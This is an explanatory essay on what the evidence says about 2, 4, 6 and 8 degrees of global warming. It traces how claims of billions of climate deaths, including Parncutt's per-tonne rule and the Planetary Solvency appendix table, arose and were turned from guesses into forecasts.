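# Global warming of 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees Celsius: what the evidence supports and where claims of collapse go beyond it

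## What a warming level is and how impacts are attached to it

Global warming is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since the nineteenth century. People have caused essentially all of it, mainly by burning fossil fuels, and researchers measure it in degrees Celsius above the average for 1850–1900. Many people take 2 degrees to be the line between a safe climate and a dangerous one. At 4 degrees the popular fear is a worldwide collapse of societies, which the writer Mark Lynas raises as a possibility in the book *Our Final Warning*. At 6 degrees it is human extinction, which Lynas thinks could become possible from about 5 degrees. The figure of 8 degrees tends to come up in talk of runaway heat. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) traces it to a simple model in which the Earth loses its decks of low cloud and warms by about another 8 degrees. To judge where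 these claims go beyond the evidence, researchers have to work out how much local heat, crop failure and flooding comes with a given global average, because these are what harm people.

### The baseline and the 20-year average

A warming level is a rise in global surface temperature, usually averaged over 20 years, above the 1850–1900 average. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no thermometer record of global temperature goes back before about 1850, so those fifty years stand in for the preindustrial climate.

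The zero point also shifts slightly whenever researchers improve the old records. The 2022 impacts report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives an example. In 2018 the panel estimated the warming from 1850–1900 to 2006–2015 at 0.87 degrees, which left 0.63 degrees before 1.5. By 2021 better data and methods had raised that estimate to 0.94 degrees, leaving 0.56. The harm that researchers had assigned to 1.5 degrees in 2018 therefore belongs at 1.57 degrees on the newer scale. The difference is too small to settle any argument about 6 degrees, but disputes over whether the world has "passed 1.5" are partly about how past warming is calculated.

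A single year above 1.5 degrees does not mean that the world has reached the 1.5-degree level, because a warming level is a long-term average. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts 2024 at 1.51 degrees above the baseline and 2025 at 1.39. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, treats a month above 1.5 degrees as weather, a single year as an early signal, a five-year average as stronger evidence, and only a 20-year average as crossing the threshold in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

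A 20-year average centred on 2025 needs temperatures up to about 2035, so researchers estimate the present level in other ways. Forster and colleagues give 1.26 degrees for the average of 2016–2025, with a range of 1.13 to 1.36, and 1.37 degrees for the warming that people had caused by 2025. The two figures are consistent because the decade's midpoint is about five years earlier and human-caused warming has been increasing by 0.27 degrees a decade.

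The global figure understates the warming people live with, because most of the planet's surface is sea, which warms less than land. Between 1850–1900 and 2016–2025, land warmed by 1.81 degrees and the ocean by 1.03. The main reason is that over the sea much of the extra heat goes into evaporation, while over drier ground more of it raises the temperature of the air. In climate models, the ratio of land to ocean warming is about 1.5 by the end of the century, somewhat below the observed ratio of about 1.75. Even at the models' lower ratio, 4 degrees of global warming means a little over 5 degrees averaged across the land.

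The economist William Nordhaus wrote in the 1970s, in a passage that Skeptical Science reproduces, that distinct climatic regimes differ by about 5 degrees. That is roughly the difference between an ice age and the warm period after it. Warming of 4 degrees would be most of that change again, but it would start from a climate that Nordhaus already placed near the warm end of the range, and it would happen within a century or two instead of thousands of years.

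Warming also sets off changes that continue long after the world reaches a given temperature. Surface temperature follows the running total of carbon dioxide emissions fairly closely, and Knutti and colleagues note that if emissions stopped at once, most of the warming would persist for centuries. Ice sheets and the deep ocean respond much more slowly. Sea level would keep rising for thousands of years at a constant temperature, and over many centuries changes in vegetation, ice and permafrost may add warming that most climate models leave out. *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a United Nations assessment in which sea level, extinct species and the carbon from thawed permafrost are among the things that cooling the planet again would not restore.

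### Where 2 and 4 degrees came from

The same passage of Nordhaus is perhaps the earliest suggestion of 2 degrees as a limit. Nordhaus wrote that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside anything observed over the last several hundred thousand years. The remark was tangential to the papers it appeared in. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, it made Nordhaus, an economist, the first person to propose temperature as a guide for climate policy.

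How the number got from there into a treaty is less clear. Researchers at IDDRI, a French policy institute, looked for the target's origin and found no clear one. In their account, 2 degrees was already in use as a marker for scientific, economic and political worries, and neither compelling evidence nor an informed choice by negotiators explains its adoption. Knutti and colleagues trace it as a policy goal to the early 1990s. The 1992 climate convention bound governments to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining "dangerous", and they settled on 2 degrees in the years after the 2009 Copenhagen conference. No scientific assessment had recommended it. Knutti and colleagues call the target a compromise between the possible and the desirable, which seems right, since scientists would also have had reasons to worry about 1.7 or 2.4 degrees.

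Four degrees became a topic in its own right at about the same time. Researchers met in Oxford in 2009 for a conference called "4 degrees and beyond", and in 2012 the World Bank published a report on a world 4 degrees warmer. The IPCC now compares results at a common set of levels, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. Six and 8 degrees are not in that set and simply continue the sequence of even numbers.

These figures are round numbers on a continuous scale, and the world at 2.1 degrees is a little worse off than at 1.9. They are not physical thresholds, where a small further rise brings a disproportionately large change. Examples of such thresholds are the heat at which a human body can no longer cool itself and the warming at which the Greenland ice sheet begins an irreversible decline. In the IPCC's projections, the number of very hot days rises gradually with warming. The table gives the number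 of days a year with a maximum above 35°C, as a range that covers the middle 90 percent of model results.

| Warming level | Europe | Asia | Africa | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees | 2–5 | 30–39 | 107–133 | 45–58 |
| 2 degrees | 4–8 | 33–45 | 116–151 | 52–68 |
| 3 degrees | 6–15 | 44–59 | 131–183 | 66–87 |
| 4 degrees | 11–22 | 57–77 | 153–210 | 81–106 |

Effects can also grow faster than warming, though. If "very hot" means hotter than a fixed cut-off for each place, such days become about six times as common with 1 degree of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2, according to figures that Knutti and colleagues cite. They generally consider most physical changes, added up over the globe, unlikely to be strongly out of proportion to warming below 4 degrees. Harm probably does rise out of proportion, because bodies, crops and flood defences have limits. Those limits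 differ from place to place, and there is no reason to expect them to fall on a whole number of degrees of global warming. For the largest thresholds in the climate itself, the tipping elements, researchers know more about the consequences of crossing them than about the temperature at which that would happen.

Anyone who says that collapse comes "at 4 degrees" needs to identify a mechanism that would take effect near 4 degrees. Kemp, who thinks the extreme risks deserve far more study, complains that academic papers calling high warming "catastrophic" or "existential" never explain how the impacts would lead to mass death.

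### From emissions to harm

Researchers use a chain of models to get from emissions to a projected harvest or death toll. The chain starts with an emission scenario, which is an assumed path of future greenhouse gas emissions. Teams that model the world's energy, economy and land use derive this path from a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the design of the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They assign the scenarios no probabilities and require only that each be plausible. They judge that the very high emission path used in much of the older impact research is no longer plausible.

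Climate models then turn emissions into warming, and the range widens because land and sea may absorb more or less of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the climate may respond more or less strongly to what stays in the air. Under a single, fairly high emissions scenario, SSP3-7.0, the IPCC's 90 percent range for warming in 2081–2100 is 2.8 to 4.6 degrees.

Large-scale patterns of warming scale quite well with the global average, but rainfall is much harder to predict from it. With 2 degrees of global warming, local annual warming reaches as much as 5 degrees, and precipitation falls by more than 20 percent in some places and rises by more than 30 percent in others. Knutti and colleagues compared models using a combined measure of wetter and drier conditions, based on rain, evaporation, soil moisture, runoff and humidity. The models showed significant changes but disagreed on their size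 or direction over about 20 percent of the land at 1 degree of global warming, and about 50 percent at 3 degrees. Projections of river flow or rain-fed harvests at 4 degrees carry this disagreement in addition to any uncertainty about the rivers or crops themselves.

An impact model uses projected local weather to calculate a consequence. A crop model simulates how maize grows through the projected seasons, a hydrological model routes rain into rivers, and a statistical formula relates daily temperatures to deaths. Researchers first have to correct known errors in the climate model's output and convert it to a finer grid, and the whole sequence is slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that in the last round it took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emission pathways to finished climate simulations, and that impact studies could only start after that. The research behind the IPCC's 2022 impacts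 report mainly used climate projections from around the time of the IPCC's previous assessment or earlier.

Exposure means the people, crops or ecosystems present where a hazard occurs, whether or not they come to harm. A projection has to assume who will be exposed, such as how many people will live on a given stretch of coast in 2080, how old they will be and what they will earn. Researchers mostly take these assumptions from a standard set of storylines called the shared socioeconomic pathways, or SSPs. They can combine one storyline with several amounts of warming, or one amount of warming with several storylines. In SSP1 population grows slowly and governments work well, while in SSP3 economic growth is slow and inequality is high. Three degrees of warming does much more damage in SSP3 than in SSP1, and the extra damage comes from the assumptions about society, not from the climate model.

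Adaptation, the changes people make to reduce harm from a given climate, such as cooling, irrigation, sea walls or moving, is probably the weakest part of impact projections. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, note that researchers have no agreed definition of a future level of adaptation. A common shortcut is to let SSP1 stand for "high adaptation". But people in SSP1 are fewer and less vulnerable to begin with, so they need to adapt less, while people in SSP3 need to adapt a lot and have few resources to do it. Many projections leave out adaptation. They are still useful for estimating what people would have to cope with, but quoting them as a count of future deaths is misleading.

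The scenarios do not yet include the effects of climate impacts on society, so the IPCC's schematic shows that link as a dashed arrow. Van Vuuren and colleagues also assume no climate impacts in any of the new scenarios, and they say that this matters most for the high ones. In a very hot scenario, people therefore keep getting richer and burning fuel as if warming did no damage. It is hard to say how including the damage would change the results. It might shrink economies and therefore emissions, making the highest warming levels harder to reach, but it would also leave people poorer than the scenario assumes when they need money to adapt.

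### Sampling the years at which a level is reached

Researchers usually describe a world at 3 degrees using climate simulations they already have. For each run, they compute a moving 20-year average of global temperature and find the first window that reaches 3 degrees. The central year of that window is the arrival date, under the rule in the IPCC's *Scenarios, global warming levels, and patterns of change*. They then take the local temperatures and rainfall from those 20 years and average them across all the runs that reach 3 degrees. Arrival dates vary widely between runs. In the raw simulations of SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario of the last round, the 3-degree window comes as early as 2027–2046 in one run and as late as 2079–2098 in another.

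This works because the route to a given warming level seems to matter little for things that respond quickly. The IPCC's continental figures for temperature and rainfall at a given level hardly differ between scenarios. Researchers can therefore still use simulations of a scenario nobody now thinks plausible to study 2 or 3 degrees of warming, since those runs pass through both levels on the way up. Much of the older impact literature remains usable in this way.

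Fewer model runs reach the higher warming levels. Runs that never reach a level are left out of its average, so the average for 4 degrees comes disproportionately from the models that warm most. Even under SSP5-8.5, the upper end of the IPCC's 90 percent range for 2081–2100 is 5.7 degrees, and the hottest single run reaches 7.2. Researchers therefore have only a few model years before 2100 to sample at 6 degrees, and none at 8.

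Impacts that develop slowly depend on the date as well as the warming level. If the world reached 3 degrees in 2060 and was still at 3 degrees in 2150, hot days would be much alike in both years, but the sea would be higher in 2150 because the ocean and ice sheets would have had ninety more years to respond. The population would also differ in size, age and wealth. People might have used the time to build sea walls, breed new crops or move away, or they might have suffered mounting losses. Which of these happened would depend more on politics and money than on climate. The speed of warming matters too. Knutti and colleagues observe that infrastructure is generally easier and cheaper to adapt with more time, and that ecosystems may be able to shift their ranges if the climate changes slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues extend their scenarios to 2500 partly so that others can study such long-run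 effects.

### Confidence language and the reasons for concern

The IPCC reviews published research, without doing new experiments, and grades what it supports. As its 2021 summary explains, it states some findings as fact and gives others a level of confidence. High confidence means robust evidence and high agreement about the finding. The IPCC uses separate terms for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Readers often confuse confidence with probability. Low confidence in a finding about a catastrophe means that the evidence is thin or conflicting, and the IPCC may have no view on how probable the catastrophe is.

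The panel's best-known way of showing how bad each warming level would be overall is a set of coloured bars nicknamed "burning embers". Since 2001 it has sorted risks into five "reasons for concern": unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total harm worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the break-up of an ice sheet. Each has a bar that changes colour as the temperature rises. White means no detectable impact. Yellow means impacts that researchers can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means severe and widespread impacts, and purple means a very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or lasting hazards and a limited ability to adapt. The bars in the IPCC's *Synthetic diagrams of global and sectoral assessments* run from 0 to 5 degrees, and those for the reasons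 for concern assume low to no adaptation.

The colours come from structured expert judgement. Each expert in a group first assesses alone how a risk changes with warming, then the group discusses the answers, and the process goes through several rounds. More than 110 authors from almost 40 countries contributed to the latest version, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*. This is a reasonable way to combine evidence in incompatible units, but it makes the result hard to check. Marbaix and colleagues concede that some bars may have no single explanation, and that in some cases readers can't trace the details without a record of the discussions.

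Between the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments, several of the colour changes moved by roughly 1 degree, which the IPCC attributed to new evidence. The colours for any given temperature have darkened from report to report, and Kemp takes this to mean that the more researchers learn, the worse the threat looks. He may be right, but a change in authors or in what they count as severe could also darken the bars, and nobody can separate these causes using the diagrams alone.

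Marbaix and colleagues collected all the bars from the panel's reports into one database. When cases of high adaptation are left out, the median risk goes from moderate to high between 1.5 degrees and about 2 to 2.3. In the regional assessments it becomes very high between 3 and 4 degrees, while in the global ones it stays closer to high. Purple marks the top of the scale, so a bar stays purple whether the harm beyond that point doubles or grows tenfold. The diagrams support the statement that at 4 degrees many risks are severe, widespread and hard to reverse. They don't support claims of billions of deaths or the end of civilisation, because no colour stands for either, but they also give no grounds for ruling such outcomes out.

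### How little research covers the higher levels

Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), used a computer search to count the temperature rises mentioned in the panel's assessment reports. In the first four reports, mentions were split about equally between warming above and below 2 degrees. The fifth and sixth mentioned lower temperatures much more often, and in the sixth only 14 percent of mentions were of warming above 2 degrees. An earlier study compared how often each temperature was mentioned with how likely it was. According to Kemp, it found that under 10 percent of mentions were of 3 degrees or more, far too few for outcomes that are both fairly likely and very harmful. The United Nations assessment that Anderson describes puts the world on course for 2.6 degrees by 2100 under current policies, which is in the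 range that the fifth and sixth reports mention less.

However, the number of mentions is only a rough measure of how much research exists. Governments made 1.5 and 2 degrees their official goals in 2015, and the panel then wrote a special report on 1.5 degrees, so its reports were bound to mention those numbers more often. A great many impact studies also use the older very high scenario, RCP8.5, in which models project 3.0 to 6.2 degrees of warming by 2081–2100. A count of temperatures misses studies that report their results only by scenario name. There is almost certainly more research on 3 to 5 degrees than the percentages suggest.

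Kemp also cites a remark from the panel's 2014 assessment that is harder to dismiss, that few studies had quantified the global impacts of warming above 3 degrees. Researchers routinely model how one crop or one river basin would respond to a very hot scenario. Estimating the combined effects of the same heat on food, health, trade and government is much harder, and few have tried, but a claim that civilisation would collapse depends on such an estimate.

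## Where the claims of billions of deaths come from

Specific death tolls for 2, 3 and 4 degrees still circulate. Most come from remarks that prominent scientists made at conferences or to journalists, from one rough calculation about tonnes of carbon, and from a table in the appendix of an actuaries' report. Nobody calculated any of them with the chain of models that researchers use to project harvests or floods.

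### Remarks about how many people a hotter Earth could support

The idea that warming might leave only half a billion people dates back to at least 2006. That year James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, told an audience that the Earth could warm by as much as 8 degrees and that a planet that hot "couldn't support much over 500 million". David Spratt, an Australian climate writer, collected this and similar remarks in a 2012 primer. Spratt quoted them again in *4BD Launch Event* (Simmens, 2026), an email discussion among people who want governments to cool the planet.

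The primer also includes a remark that Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, made at a congress in Copenhagen in March 2009. He was discussing the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people it could support under given conditions of climate, technology and diet. According to Spratt, he said it would fall below 1 billion at 4 degrees. In 2015, when Schellnhuber was advising Pope Francis, critics accused him of wanting to cut the world's population to a billion. He replied, in Late Night Live's *Meet John Schellnhuber*, that he had meant a world "six or eight degrees" warmer. In National Catholic Register's *German Climatologist Refutes Claims He Promotes Population Control*, he said "maybe" eight degrees and added that estimates of carrying capacity since the 1700s have ranged from 100 million to 100 billion. He had no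 obvious reason to change the temperature, since the accusation wasn't about it, but he may have misremembered a lecture from six years earlier. Whichever temperature he gave in Copenhagen, it was a rough estimate of something scholars have never been able to establish.

Kevin Anderson, then director of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, spoke to *The Scotsman* that September at the end of the Oxford conference on 4 degrees. The newspaper reported that he believed about half a billion people, or 10 percent of the population, would survive warming of 4 degrees. In the quotation that Spratt reproduces in the Simmens discussion, Anderson said that with nine billion people by 2050 and warming of "4C, 5C or 6C", "you might have half a billion people surviving". The reporter mentioned only the lowest of these temperatures and left out the "might". Half a billion is also about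 6 percent of nine billion, not 10. Anderson did call it extremely unlikely that the world could warm by 4 degrees without mass death, but his figure of half a billion was a judgement, unsupported by any published calculation.

The Guardian misquoted Johan Rockström, who also became a director of the Potsdam Institute. In May 2019 its journalist Gaia Vince asked him about a world 4 degrees warmer. The article as first published, which Pearls and Irritations reprinted, quoted him as saying it was difficult to see how the Earth could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". The newspaper later corrected the quotation to "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". Rockström therefore doubted that the Earth could support even four billion people, not half a billion as first reported. His main reason was food, but he also cited the loss of biodiversity and constant fires and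 droughts.

In August 2019 Spratt's blog, Climate Code Red (2019), cited the wrong version in reply to people who complained that no science supported such claims. Spratt was still quoting it in the email discussion of March 2026. By August of that year he used the corrected wording in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (Spratt, 2026).

Schellnhuber and Rockström were both talking about how many people the Earth could support. Their figures can't be turned into a death toll because neither man said how long the decline in capacity would take. If capacity fell to four billion over two centuries, populations could shrink largely through fewer births, but if it fell that far in twenty years, billions of people would starve.

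### Labels and books

In a 2017 paper, Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan called warming above 1.5 degrees "dangerous", above 3 degrees "catastrophic" and above 5 degrees "unknown", a category in which they included threats to human existence. According to Scientific American's *The Window Is Closing to Avoid Dangerous Global Warming*, they put the chance of passing 5 degrees by 2100 at 1 in 20. They estimated that such warming could expose most of the world's people to deadly heat and 2.5 billion to viruses linked to warming.

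These figures count people exposed to dangerous heat, not deaths. Most people survive a dangerous heatwave, and how many do depends on their age, their work and whether they can get cool. Ramanathan asked who would put their grandchildren on a plane with a 1 in 20 chance of crashing. In the paper, 1 in 20 is the chance of reaching a temperature whose consequences he and his co-author had labelled unknown, so his comparison wrongly treats reaching that temperature as equivalent to a crash.

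Books have probably done more than any paper to link particular disasters to particular degrees of warming. Mark Lynas based *Six Degrees* (2007) on published studies, with a chapter for each degree, and relied on evidence about ancient hot climates for the highest temperatures. The book won the Royal Society's science book prize in 2008. This approach makes a scattered literature readable, but the studies in a chapter use different models, scenarios and dates, and readers see their results combined into a single world where everything goes wrong at once. In *Our Final Warning* (2020), Lynas moved the worst outcomes to lower temperatures. National Catholic Reporter interviewed him about living happily with "the knowledge of looming doom".

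Lynas has since become a sharp critic of projected climate death tolls. In a post on his website, Lynas (2023) wrote that in more than two decades of work on climate he had never come across a figure of a billion deaths at 2 degrees, and that projecting a total is "likely an impossible task". He did not withdraw the warnings in his books, and he still thinks the emergency justifies civil disobedience.

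David Wallace-Wells wrote the other well-known account, a 2017 essay in *New York* magazine called "The Uninhabitable Earth", and expanded it into a book in 2019. He organized the material by type of harm, such as heat, hunger and disease, and was open about describing worst cases. Climate scientists who reviewed the essay accepted that the dangers were real but objected to his suggestion that large parts of the planet could become uninhabitable within the century, and to his treatment of methane from thawing permafrost as a near-term threat. In 2022 he wrote that the likely range of warming this century had narrowed to between 2 and 3 degrees, well below the warming he had described five years earlier. His view of how hot it would get had changed much more than his view of how bad a given temperature would be.

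### A death for every thousand tonnes

The claim that 2 degrees of warming will kill a billion people is based on a calculation by Richard Parncutt, a musicologist at the University of Graz, in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019). Lynas went through the calculation step by step.

Parncutt starts with the roughly 10 million people a year who now die of causes connected with poverty. As a best case he supposes that 2 degrees of warming raises this by 30 percent, or 3 million deaths a year, for a century. That makes 300 million. For the worst case he lists further dangers, such as failing water supplies as glaciers vanish, and supposes that any one of them might kill 10 million people a year for a century, which is a billion deaths each. He settles on 3 billion as a realistic worst case. He then takes the point midway between the two cases on a logarithmic scale:

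√(300 million × 3 billion) ≈ 950 million, or about 1 billion deaths

People can burn roughly a trillion tonnes of carbon before the world reaches 2 degrees. A trillion divided by a billion is a thousand, so one person dies for each thousand tonnes. (This is carbon, not carbon dioxide. A thousand tonnes of carbon makes about 3,700 tonnes of the gas.)

Campaigners and journalists usually reverse the calculation, dividing a trillion tonnes by a thousand tonnes per death to get a billion deaths. That can't serve as evidence for the billion, because the thousand was derived from it. The result depends entirely on the 30 percent and the 10 million a year, and Parncutt cites no study for either number. Lynas calls them guesses, and says that a mathematical model with two guesses as inputs can only produce a third. He also criticizes the authors' credentials and the 2019 paper's publication in a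 psychology journal, while conceding that this is close to an ad hominem argument. The calculation is short enough to judge without it. For comparison, Lynas cites a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 climate deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, one-twelfth of Parncutt's best case.

The figure became famous through a second paper, *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* (Pearce and Parncutt, 2023). Pearce and Parncutt make a decent case for counting deaths, arguing that everybody understands casualties and that economic measures tend to hide their moral weight. In the abstract, they hold "mainly richer humans" responsible for killing roughly a billion "mainly poorer humans" if warming reaches 2 degrees this century. The University of Graz (2023) listed more than 180 news reports within about a month.

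Joshua Pearce, an engineer who works mainly on solar power, said at the time that the rule was only an order-of-magnitude estimate and that the true number was probably between a tenth of a person and ten people per thousand tonnes. For a trillion tonnes, that means 100 million to 10 billion deaths, and the upper figure is more people than are alive. Pearce and Parncutt also reviewed other work on deaths per tonne and, according to Spratt, found that it converged on their rule. This is weak support for the rule, because estimates could differ a hundredfold and still fit within the range.

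The rule also assumes that every tonne of carbon kills the same number of people. The warming per tonne is nearly constant, but the rule also requires each tenth of a degree to cause the same number of deaths, whether it comes at 1 degree or at 3, and whether people are poor or rich by then. Spratt scales the estimate up to 3 degrees and gets 450 million to 4.5 billion deaths, but warns that the linear relationship is based on conditions far milder than those later this century. Deaths at high temperatures would be higher than the rule predicts if harm accelerates with warming, or lower if growing wealth and better adaptation protect people, and the rule provides no way to tell which is more likely.

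Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, brought the claim of a billion deaths to a large audience. He had earlier used a bigger number, telling the BBC in August 2019 that science predicts the "slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century". Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* collected responses from scientists, most of whom knew of no research to support the prediction. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture at the University of California, Davis, found it hard to see how even the worst scenarios for food could lead to more than the low hundreds of millions of deaths. Patrick Brown, then at San Jose State University, pointed out a common misreading behind such fears. A projected 10 percent fall in yields usually means 10 percent below what farmers would have grown without climate change,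 which may still be more than they grow today.

In 2023 Hallam read out the sentence from Pearce and Parncutt's abstract on another BBC programme. According to Lynas, he called the billion deaths "effectively locked in" and spoke of "the objective reality of physics". The presenter, Nick Robinson, did not ask where the number came from. Hallam had named his source, so Lynas could check it.

### The Planetary Solvency table

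By 2026 Hallam had switched to a figure of 4 billion, from a more respectable source. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should manage climate risk as insurers manage the risk of insolvency. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, published the report with the University of Exeter in January 2025. An appendix contains a table for rating how bad an outcome is. These are four of its columns.

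| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | over 4 billion | 3 degrees or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | over 2 billion | 2 degrees or more by 2050 |
| Decimation | 10% or more | over 800 million | limited to 2 degrees by 2050 |
| Severe | 5% or more | over 400 million | limited to 1.5 degrees by 2050, after an overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | over 80 million | below 1.5 degrees by 2050, with little overshoot |

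Risk managers use a table like this to put different kinds of risk on one scale, with separate definitions in each column. "Extreme" means more than 4 billion deaths in the mortality column and 3 degrees of warming by 2050 in the climate column. The table does not imply that the warming would cause the deaths. Trust and colleagues write in the main text that a catastrophic level of warming does not mean an immediate catastrophe in deaths. They rate the present climate "severe" and present mortality "limited". They also leave mortality off their chart of risks because so little research exists on large-scale loss of life. The caption describes the definitions as illustrative, and a note above the table in the version online in March 2026 says that such a matrix is "not a prediction or central scenario".

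The table is still easy to misread, and its authors are partly to blame. It lists "catastrophic" warming before 2050 as highly likely, defined as a chance of at least 90 percent. Anyone who reads across the row will conclude that two billion people are almost certain to die within 25 years. The table also lists "extreme" warming by 2050 as possible to likely. Robert Chris, writing in another branch of the Simmens discussion, noticed that "possible" means 40 to 60 percent, or roughly even odds of 3 degrees by mid-century. Those odds look much too high, because at the recent pace of human-caused warming the world would be at about 2 degrees in 2050.

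The 50 percent loss of GDP comes from an earlier report by the actuaries and Exeter, published in 2023. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* used a reverse stress test, in which a firm starts from its own ruin and works back to what could cause it. It started from "50% GDP destruction" and estimated that this would happen between 2070 and 2090, depending on the settings of the formula. Spratt found that other settings gave losses of 30 or 80 percent. The report also claimed that most assets become uninsurable at 4 degrees, and with them the economy. Spratt traced the only footnote for this claim to a remark by the head of the insurer AXA about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

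None of this shows that the loss would be small. Trust and colleagues cite published estimates for 3 degrees that range from 2 to 44 percent, and they argue that a prudent manager would start from the highest and lower it as evidence comes in. But an assumption made for a stress test is now presented as a finding. In the press release from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2025), the lead author, Sandy Trust, says that the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction" unless policy changes. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, reported it as a forecast in *Actuary Group Forecasts Climate Change to Have Massive GDP Hit* (2025). The University of Exeter later wrote in *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* that the team had "predicted" the loss.

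The press release gave no figure for deaths. The Guardian took its figure from the appendix and reported that with 3 degrees or more by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths". The article did not mention that the numbers were illustrative. Right after the death figure, it reported Trust's warning that there was no realistic plan to avoid "this scenario". In the press release, that warning follows a passage on tipping points and lost GDP.

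Few other outlets reported the figure. Media Lens, a group that monitors the British press, wrote on ZNetwork that it had found no report of it in any other national newspaper, and called the silence "propaganda by omission". It reads the table as an estimate of at least 4 billion deaths, and takes the figure's place in an appendix as a sign that somebody had buried it. A simpler explanation is that the authors did not consider it a finding.

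Hallam launched a campaign called 4 Billion Dead in March 2026. Its wording got stronger as the year went on. In a notice for a silent procession through London in April, 4 Billion Dead (2026) describes 4 billion deaths as "a distinct possibility this century". By the summer, the campaign was saying, in a call that ZNetwork quotes, that the British insurance industry had produced a report "predicting at least 4 billion deaths at 3C of global warming". According to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check*, Hallam has also said that a court accepted the figure as an "agreed fact" in a trial in which Just Stop Oil activists were acquitted.

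That fact-check and Spratt's article both appeared in August 2026. Neither author plays down climate change. Spratt has spent years arguing that official reports understate it, and David Armstrong McKay, who wrote the fact-check, is known for research on tipping points. Spratt calculated that if the world reaches 2 degrees around 2040, two billion deaths by then would mean about 130 million a year, starting now, which he found "simply not credible". He did not think four billion deaths at 3 degrees was absurd as a worst case, if that meant the total over the centuries in which the seas rise and farmland fails.

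The report's authors have said little about the figures. One of them agreed with Armstrong McKay that the death figures do not come from any specific analysis. They were a hypothetical worst case for trying out the method, and more detailed work was to follow. Spratt has a stronger statement, that the figures are "absolutely NOT forecasts or predictions", but he got it through a colleague who knew the authors. He wrote in the Simmens discussion that, as of March 2026, they had not said so in public.

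Nobody has explained where the numbers came from. The colleague first heard that they were from *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and others, but Kemp replied that the paper contains no forecasts of mortality. Spratt then inferred that Trust and colleagues had copied the percentages for lost GDP into the deaths column. The arithmetic fits, since 50 percent of eight billion people is 4 billion and the other rows match too. If he is right, the death figures have no basis, because a country can lose much of its income without losing a similar share of its people. Spratt gives the example of the United States in the Great Depression, when output fell by 30 percent and death rates did not rise. No author has confirmed his inference. The threshold for "decimation" may well have started out as a share of people instead, because Trust and colleagues adapted their terms from *Climate Endgame*,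 which defines the word as the loss of at least 10 percent of the world's population. Somebody may simply have chosen five round percentages and used them for both columns.

The team has since been more careful. When it launched a new risk tool in 2025, it said that 2 degrees of warming by 2050 could come with a 25 percent loss of GDP and more than a billion people needing humanitarian aid. The announcement of its next report, the University of Exeter's *Underestimates in global warming pose major climate and financial risks* (2026), contains no death toll.

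### How a guess becomes a forecast, and what can be said for guessing

In most of these cases, the person who first gave the number attached conditions that other people removed. They replace a range of temperatures with the lowest one, and "might" with "will". Hallam has gone further with the actuaries' table, calling its death tolls "the minimum".

People also mistake counts of those at risk for counts of deaths. Michael MacCracken, an American climate scientist, gave an example in the Simmens discussion. American tornado forecasters may say that 60 million people are at risk, and the next day four or six have died. He wondered whether the 4 billion had begun as a count of people at risk. As far as anyone can tell, it had not, but Xu and Ramanathan's figures did, and readers easily take those for deaths.

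People who repeat the claim also tend to attribute it to a more authoritative source. They present a definition from the appendix of *Planetary Solvency* as a prediction by the British insurance industry, which did not write the document. On an opening page, the actuaries' institute states that the views are the authors' own and describes the work as "thought leadership" open to challenge.

People who use these numbers have a serious defence, which is that nobody has better ones. When a reader asked Armstrong McKay for a sounder estimate, he replied that he knew of few attempts to make one, because models of the world economy are cruder than climate models and people's choices are hard to predict. Scientists who wait for good evidence before speaking will therefore say nothing about the outcomes that matter most. Trust and colleagues argue that "a best estimate is better than no estimate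 at all". They point out that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, while governments accept far worse odds on the climate.

Peter Kalmus, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made a similar point about Hallam's claim of 6 billion deaths. He agreed with the other reviewers at Science Feedback that science does not predict this. But he did not see how anyone could confidently rule it out, given the possibility of a climate-related nuclear war, and he declined to rate the claim.

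This defence justifies planning for disasters that nobody can rule out, but it doesn't show that the science predicts them, which is what the campaigners need. Insurers can work out a 1-in-200 loss because they have long records of claims. No such records exist for a world at 4 degrees, and none of the people who gave these death tolls worked out how likely those tolls were.

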